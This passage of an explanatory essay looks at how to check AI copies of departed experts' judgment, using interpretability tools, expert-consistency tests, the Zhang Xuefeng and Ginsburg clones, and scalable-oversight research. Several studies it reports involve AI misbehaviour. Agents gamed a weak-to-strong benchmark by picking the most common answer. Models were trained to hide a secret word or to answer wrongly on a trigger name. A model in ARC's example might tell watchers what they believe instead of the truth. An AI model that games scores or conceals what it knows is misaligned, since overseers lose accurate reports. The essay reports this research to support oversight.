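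Skill files add another difficulty because they often contain the expert's reasons, which the model can repeat without having used them. A copy of the loan officer might decide from its general training that a café looks like a safe borrower, then cite her rule that illness can excuse late payment. The bank could check for this, even after the officer has left, by reversing the rule in a test version of the file so that illness never excuses late payment. If the copy still lends to the café but gives a different reason, the rule was not determining its decision. This check would show whether the copy uses the file, but not whether the file describes the officer correctly.

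### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network passes information to the next as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how the network uses them.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with the activations behind it. The results indicate that faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in how content moves through the network, not in any single layer.

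Other tools turn activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of its information. The team gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools.

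Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a related method, which trains one model to answer questions about another model's activations. The method recovered a secret word from a model that had been trained to give hints about the word without ever stating it, as in the game Taboo. A tester might similarly be able to discover that a copy of the loan officer was using information missing from its written reasons, such as the applicant's neighbourhood.

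These descriptions can be wrong. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports that a similar tool's output was often plausible but lost a great deal of information, and was usually a guess about the surrounding text. In the café's case, a tool that guessed from context would mention the hospital stay because it is in the application, whether or not it affected the decision.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic has turned mainly to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but found this difficult. Monitors that Anthropic uses in practice rely on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described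 a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Lindsey also explains why the need is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An organisation that moves a skill file to a newer model may therefore get better decisions but less informative explanations.

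Some researchers are more optimistic about a full explanation. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, is that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence that each neuron does a limited job that a short description can capture and predict. Many researchers had thought that networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make such descriptions hopeless. If Goodfire's researchers are right, engineers may eventually trace a single decision through the network.

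That would reveal how the copy decides, but nobody can read the expert's reasoning in the same way. A tester could use activations to identify the cues the copy relies on, use matched cases to identify the cues the officer relies on, and compare the two. The tester should also alter the activations and see whether the decision changes, because a model can represent a cue without using it. Reading or altering activations requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model generally does not have. Fraser-Taliente's team has released versions of its tool for popular open models. No published study seems to have applied any of these methods to a copy of a named expert.

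### How good a standard the expert is

All these tests except those based on outcomes treat the expert's answer as correct, but experts are not perfectly consistent. Suppose the loan officer has a usual answer to each application and gives it with probability *q*. If she judges the same application twice, her decisions will match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they match 90% of the time, *q* is about 0.95. A copy that always gave her usual answer would then agree with her recorded decisions about 95% of the time, more often than she agrees with herself. Hoffman's formula for a judge of intelligence showed the same pattern in 1960.

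An ideal copy of this officer would disagree with her on about 16 of the 300 held-out cases, because she slipped on about that many. Agreement on all 300 would be a warning sign, because a copy that matches her slips has probably seen the answers. Having the expert judge some cases twice before the test begins would establish what a good score is.

Experts also change their minds. Dennett later wished he had added a sentence to one of his answers, so even the text the specialists were trying to find was not quite what he wanted to say. Kassis warns that a file may preserve a position the expert has since abandoned, or turn a remark about particular circumstances into a general rule. Testers should record when the expert gave each answer and check any important view that rests on old material.

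An expert who sees the copy's answer first may be drawn towards it, especially if it is fluent and uses their own phrases, so the expert should decide each case before seeing it. Where the two answers differ, a colleague can remove the names and show the expert both, with the reasons for each. If the expert stands by the original decision, the copy needs correcting. The expert may instead prefer the copy's answer and recognise their own as a slip, or say that either would do. It is worth recording that a decision was a close call, so that a successor does not mistake it for a rule.

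## When no qualified checker remains, 2024 to 2026

Most ways of testing an AI copy of a loan officer's judgment require the officer herself, or at least someone who could do her job. Once she has left, her bank can be in one of three positions.

Her colleagues, if they are still there, can judge whether the copy's decision on a new application is sound, but not whether she would have made it, since good loan officers sometimes differ. A few years later, they may have come to rely on the copy and see its answer before forming their own, so their approval is weaker evidence than it was. Eventually the bank may have nobody who can judge an application unaided. Staff can run the copy and read its explanations, but they can't tell whether an explanation is good or only sounds good.

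| Who remains | Tests that still work | What nobody can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Peers of the expert | Peers judge new cases; staff rerun held-out cases that the expert decided | Whether this expert would have decided a new kind of case the same way |
| Peers who rely on the system | Peers decide before seeing its answer; testers plant wrong answers and count how many the peers catch | How much the peers' approval is worth, if nobody tests them without the system |
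| Nobody who can judge a case unaided | Measured outcomes; the expert's held-out cases; checks that the facts behind an instruction still hold | Whether the answer to an unfamiliar case is sound, before the result arrives |

An organisation can gradually lose the people qualified to check its AI system without noticing, because the system keeps producing answers. The plant that made Fogbank lost almost everyone who knew the process within about a decade of closing its production line.

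### Copies of people who have died

Zhang Xuefeng advised Chinese families on which universities and courses to choose, and was famous for blunt verdicts, such as telling students not to study journalism. He died on 24 March 2026, aged 41. Soon afterwards a developer published a skill file, zhangxuefeng.skill, based on his public interviews, his writings and a timeline of his life, according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026).

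Hu (2026) reports in *AI还无法复制张雪峰* ("AI still cannot copy Zhang Xuefeng") that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models discussed making an AI copy of Zhang with his company in 2025. Zhang was enthusiastic, but the project came to nothing. If it had gone ahead, he could have corrected the copy himself. Jiang Guanjun, who leads work on algorithms at Qwen, told Hu that a model given all of a person's work documents can often answer new questions well in that person's style. But he thought it could copy only part of the person, because childhood experiences affect how people later respond to the same question.

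The 2026 skill file has three parts. One covers Zhang's life, from a county in Heilongjiang province through a degree in water supply and drainage to founding his company. Another lists five ideas he reasoned with, including that the choice of course matters more than effort and that students should work backwards from the jobs they could get. The last prescribes his way of talking, with a set-up, a reversal and a punchline, and bans words such as "perhaps" and "it depends on the person".

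Zhang did talk like that, so the ban makes the persona more convincing. It also removes the words that would help a family tell a well-supported answer from a guess. When a tester asked whether a student would have better chances in Nanjing or Hefei, the agent looked up official data and answered that Nanjing's province has 11 universities on a national list of leading institutions, while Hefei's has three. It then put the advantage at 20 to 30 exam points, with the same confidence. The number of universities alone cannot support that estimate, because the advantage also depends on how many students compete for the places.

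Plenty of people could check such answers. Wu Liang, the general manager of Zhang's company, told Dahe Daily (2026) that it still had about 450 employees at the end of November 2026. But these employees did not make the skill file. The OECD's *Unauthorized AI Clone of Zhang Xuefeng Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2026) records that developers built it without consent and that his company was investigating. The company also sells an advice package for 18,999 yuan, so it has a commercial reason to object to a free copy, whether or not the copy's advice is good.

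Who should correct the copy depends on the mistake. Anybody can fix a misquotation of Zhang by checking the recording, or replace an old admission score with the official one. If the file recommends a course he would have warned against, his former colleagues are the best people to object, but they would be giving their own opinion of what he would have said, so the file should record it under their names, not his.

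*Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security* (Chen, 2026) quotes Wang Yegang, a law professor, who says that people who discover they have been copied can demand that the developer delete the data and destroy the model. After a person dies, Chinese law lets close relatives seek remedies if someone uses the person's likeness without consent. Even if relatives can have a copy shut down, they may be poor judges of its advice on engineering degrees.

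A convincing persona can also lend a person's authority to claims unrelated to their expertise. In June 2026 a parent came across a video of an AI-generated Zhang predicting the essay topics for that year's university entrance exam. She told 长江云新闻 that she would almost have believed it if she hadn't known he was dead (*有人用AI复活张雪峰预测高考题AI合成张雪峰视频涉多重侵权*, 2026).

### What the person held and what they would hold now

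In 2022 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a model that answered questions as Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice who had died in 2020. It drew on about 600,000 words of her legal opinions, interviews and speeches. A journalist asked it whether she agreed with the court's leaked draft opinion in *Dobbs*, which was about to end the constitutional right to abortion. According to Mediaite's *‘2000 Mules Is a Very Good Movie’*, its answer was yes, followed by the explanation that women have a constitutional right to choose an abortion. That explanation fits Ginsburg's record but contradicts the model's answer.

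The model also praised *2000 Mules*, a film released more than a year after her death, and added, "I saw it the other night." Paul Schiff Berman, one of Ginsburg's former law clerks, asked it a simple legal question and was unimpressed, according to Business Insider. AI21 largely agreed with him and described the model as a "fun demo, not a product". Today's far better models would be unlikely to make these mistakes, but it would still be unclear what a copy of Ginsburg should answer about a case she never saw.

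The copy could answer in at least three ways. It could report what she said about abortion, with dates. It could apply the principles in her opinions to the new case. Or it could predict what she would think now had she lived, including any change of mind. A reader can check a report against her published words, and her former clerks can judge whether an application of her principles is reasonable, but nobody can check the prediction.

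Even reporting Ginsburg's views takes some care. She supported abortion rights but criticised *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established them nationally, for going too far too fast, and would have preferred to base those rights on women's equality. An AI copy based only on her votes would miss these reservations, while one based only on her criticism might wrongly predict that she would have joined the majority in *Dobbs*, which overturned *Roe* in 2022.

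Zhang's advice has the same ambiguity. He concluded "Don't study journalism" by working backwards from the jobs that graduates could get. If newspapers began hiring again, a copy that had stored his method could look up the new figures and recommend journalism, while one that had stored the conclusion would keep repeating it. Zhang might have changed his advice too, but he may also have disliked the subject for reasons he never mentioned. A copy should by default state what the person held and when, and label anything further as someone else's inference.

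### Instructions that go stale

The developer of Zhang's skill file warns that its answers may be out of date and that families must rely on the official prospectus. The warning is necessary because Chinese universities revise hundreds of thousands of enrolment plans every year. But outdated instructions are more dangerous than outdated facts of this kind, which an agent can fairly easily correct by looking them up.

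The accounts clerk's instruction was not to restart a stalled payment queue on the last working day of the month, because the bank's file arrives late that day and a restart would pay everyone twice. If the bank began sending its late file on the 15th instead, the instruction would be out of date, but its wording would be the same. An agent that found a stalled queue on the 15th would see no instruction against restarting it and would pay everyone twice.

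In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this silent staleness and measure how well AI agents can repair it. They wrote skill files for 57 software projects, with an expert choosing and correcting each set, then took 105 later releases of those projects. The median release made 92 lines of the skill files wrong. Six agents received the old files and the complete list of changes to the software, and had to correct the wrong lines without changing the rest.

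The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7% on a measure that combines the share of wrong lines an agent changed with the share of its changes that were warranted. The worst scored 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed about 75% of the wrong lines, but roughly 44% of the lines it changed were not on the list of wrong ones. When the researchers told the agents which files to look at in the 20 hardest releases, the average score rose from 32.8% to 45%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty.

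Duan and colleagues chose releases that they knew would make the files wrong, so these results do not show how often files become outdated. The agents also ran on models from early 2026, and later models would probably do better. But software developers publish a list of what they have changed, which gave the agents a great advantage over anyone maintaining a copy of a retired expert. Nobody publishes such a list when employers lose interest in a degree, or when customers of Collins's master baker start to expect a different loaf.

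Another approach is to check a skill file's assumptions before anything goes wrong. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGuard, a program that picks out the assumptions a file depends on, such as a software package's version or a service's address, and tests whether they still hold. It ignores details that the file merely mentions. With the best model, it found 76% of known problems and raised no false alarms. In a study of 49 real skill files, 86% of the live problems it reported were genuine by a conservative count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills from earlier that year, found that hardly any systems looked for such problems in advance.

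SkillGuard could not test the clerk's instruction as it stands, but it suggests how to improve it. The clerk could add that the rule holds only while the bank's month-end file arrives after 6 p.m., and name the log that shows when the file arrived. A program, or a person with no payments experience, could then check the condition every month.

### Fewer people able to check

Doctors have provided some of the clearest evidence that people who use AI may get worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before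 the system arrived and in the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and an association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

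According to the review, the study compared two periods in one country and had no control group that never used AI. The season, the mix of patients or some other change could explain part of the drop. This objection is stronger because, in the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without it. Either AI was not much help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study is a good reason to measure unaided skill, but it does not establish how much of that skill the doctors lost.

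Peers who have kept their skills can also be poor checkers, because they defer to the system. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. If a hospital had asked them to approve a copy's answers, their approval would have been weaker evidence than the hospital thought.

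The supply of checkers also depends on whether beginners get the chance to become experts. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled this in 2025 as an exchange in which apprentices, who usually can't afford to pay for training, do routine work in return for it. Suppose that training a junior lawyer costs a firm £60,000 of a partner's time, and that over three years the junior does routine work worth £90,000 more than their wages. The firm gains £30,000. If cheap AI cuts that £90,000 surplus to £40,000, the firm loses £20,000 on every junior and may stop training them, although it will still need partners in 15 years.

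AI can also strengthen the bargain if it makes fully trained lawyers much more productive, because juniors then have more to gain from training and may accept lower pay to get it. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the outcome depends on which of these effects is larger.

In Enrique Ide's 2025 model, automating beginners' work raises output immediately, but later workers learn less from experienced colleagues and so have less to pass on. Ide estimated that this could lower long-run US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. At the upper end, the economy would be about 10% smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. These estimates are rough and assume that people learn mainly by working beside experts. Ide also found that AI assistants could offset some of the loss by giving beginners expert advice, but that having that advice available might lead beginners to put less effort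 into learning from experience.

Employment data are consistent with these models but don't confirm them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. Fewer young people in these jobs now should mean fewer people with ten years' experience in the mid-2030s. But job counts don't measure skill, and firms that hire fewer beginners might train each one better.

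### Novices who learn from AI

There is also good evidence that AI can pass on expertise. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, based on what had worked in past conversations. Agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was around 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

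The assistant sometimes went down, so the researchers could see what the agents had learned. Agents who had used it for some time still worked faster during these outages than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned some of the methods of the company's best agents, as the novice chick sexers did from a sheet of paper. This is direct evidence that relying on AI does not always leave people less able to work alone.

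The results for colonoscopy are less clear. In a randomised trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, less experienced doctors found adenomas in 27% of patients without AI and 42% with it. For experienced doctors, the figures were 43% and 44%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial did not measure how well the doctors could do without AI afterwards.

Beginners in customer support can learn from a machine more easily because they find out within minutes whether a reply worked, and the same problems recur. A loan officer waits years to learn whether a café repays its loan. A beginner who has learned the usual answers from an AI copy of an expert's judgment may be no better at spotting an application that those answers don't fit.

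### Substitutes for an expert checker

Where measured outcomes arrive soon, they are the best substitute because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. Even so, a moderate decline takes a long time to detect. If a copy's mistakes raised the share of loans that default from 4% to 6%, the bank would need about 1,900 loans from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test. The bank also doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, though it could find out by approving a few of those applications at random if it can afford the losses. No such experiment is available for Zhang's clients, who each go to one university and never see how they would have done at another.

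Held-out cases can still test the copy after the expert leaves if somebody seals them beforehand, so that the people who maintain the copy never see them. The bank can run them whenever it changes the model underneath the skill file. But each run reveals a little about the cases, and if staff edit the file until it passes, the cases become training material. Splitting 300 cases into three sealed batches of 100 allows three fresh tests, but a perfect score on 100 cases shows only that the rate of disagreement is probably below 3%, and can't establish that it is below 1%. Sealed cases also become outdated, because they test whether the copy still decides as the officer did in 2026, which may be the wrong way to decide in 2036.

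Recorded rationales help with that, because they let people ask whether the reason behind an old decision still applies. They only help if the reader can understand the reason and the reason is true. Medical students' belief that bacteria eat glucose would have been a clear and convincing rationale in a hospital's records, but a false one. A rationale is most useful to people with little experience if it names a fact they can check, as the improved payment instruction does.

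An organisation could also build several copies separately and examine the cases on which they disagree. Suppose two copies each get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they share as many mistakes as the radiologist and her copy did, the figure is 7.4%, so their agreement adds very little evidence that an answer is right.

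Copies that share an expert, a set of records or an underlying model will probably share mistakes, and even people working separately make some of the same ones. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people each write a program to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than would be expected by chance. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Comparing copies can therefore reveal some mistakes, but agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

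The most direct remedy is to keep some people in practice. A bank with 10,000 applications a year could have five officers decide 5% of them before seeing the copy's answer. Each officer would decide 100 cases a year unaided, about two a week. A situation that arises once in 1,000 cases would reach a given officer about once in ten years, so the bank would also need invented cases, much as airlines use simulators for engine failures.

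Research on airline pilots suggests what such practice should cover. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft had held up well, even though they seldom used it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Those who let their attention wander while the automation was flying did worst. If the same is true of loan officers, filling in forms by hand now and then will not keep them fit to check a copy, because they would still lose the ability to think through a case.

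Unaided practice preserves skill only in people who already have it. It also costs money every year, and a manager who sees that the copy's judgments match the officers' will be tempted to stop paying for it.

### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors

Researchers in AI safety work on the closely related problem of how people can supervise a model whose knowledge exceeds their own. Nobody can tell whether a supervision method works if nobody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, which uses a model whose knowledge of a subject falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the results.

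Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022, using exam questions and questions about long passages that people had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than the model alone or people without it. An organisation whose expert is about to leave can use the same design as a rehearsal. For a month, her successors run the AI copy of her judgment and correct it without consulting her, and she grades their decisions afterwards. If they approve bad answers, the organisation finds out while she can still teach them to recognise such answers.

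Another method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges could not see. Human judges reached the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without a debate. In later experiments by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which used weaker models as judges, debate helped when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could, but results were mixed when the judge was only less capable. A bank with no qualified loan officers is closer to the second case, because its staff can read the whole application but may not know how to assess it.

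In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees grows. They rated models on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point gap means the stronger side would win about 91% of ordinary games. At that gap, the weaker overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debates but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, one of which was finding a flaw hidden in code.

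Weak-to-strong training asks whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from a supervisor that does it badly. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong. They measured success by how much of the gap the strong model closed:

recovery = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, simple training recovered about a quarter of the gap, and recovery rose to nearly 80% with a method that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the supervisor's. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a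 task that resembles expert judgment more than most of the others.

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that, in a smaller experiment with chat preferences, its human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap and a team of AI agents that designed and tested its own methods had recovered 97%. The agents' best method recovered 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 47% on coding, but gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training a full-sized Claude model. Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, such as choosing the most common answer, and people had to notice and exclude those results. The agents could improve so quickly because a computer scored every attempt against the correct answers, which an organisation without a checker cannot do.

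Weak-to-strong training works because the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so the supervisor only has to elicit it. It fails if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the strong model can learn. A bank's inexperienced staff might all overrate applicants with tidy paperwork, and a model trained on their decisions would probably do the same.

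A third line of research tries to get a model to report what it has worked out, even if its supervisors could not have worked it out themselves. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, a model guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The people would believe the diamond was safe, while the model might have information showing that it was gone.

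If they train the model to answer questions about the vault using only situations they understand, it could learn either to report what it has inferred or to predict what the people watching would believe. Both strategies give the same answers in every training case and differ only when people are mistaken. The engineer's three pump repairs left the same kind of ambiguity, but the engineer could settle it by choosing a contractor for a new job, whereas here nobody watching can supply the deciding answer.

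Alex Mallen and colleagues tested a partial solution by training models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question. They trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity. The probe closed 89% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This suggests that a probe trained on cases people can check may work on some they can't. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions too, which is how they could tell that the probe had missed a quarter of the gap.

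All these methods can draw out only what is in the model. A language model may well contain more knowledge of credit, law and the restaurant trade than a bank's remaining staff have, and better supervision could get the model to apply that knowledge to a loan. But it will not recover what the officer had learned about one local landlord, who always pays his debts late but in full, unless she told somebody or her records show it.
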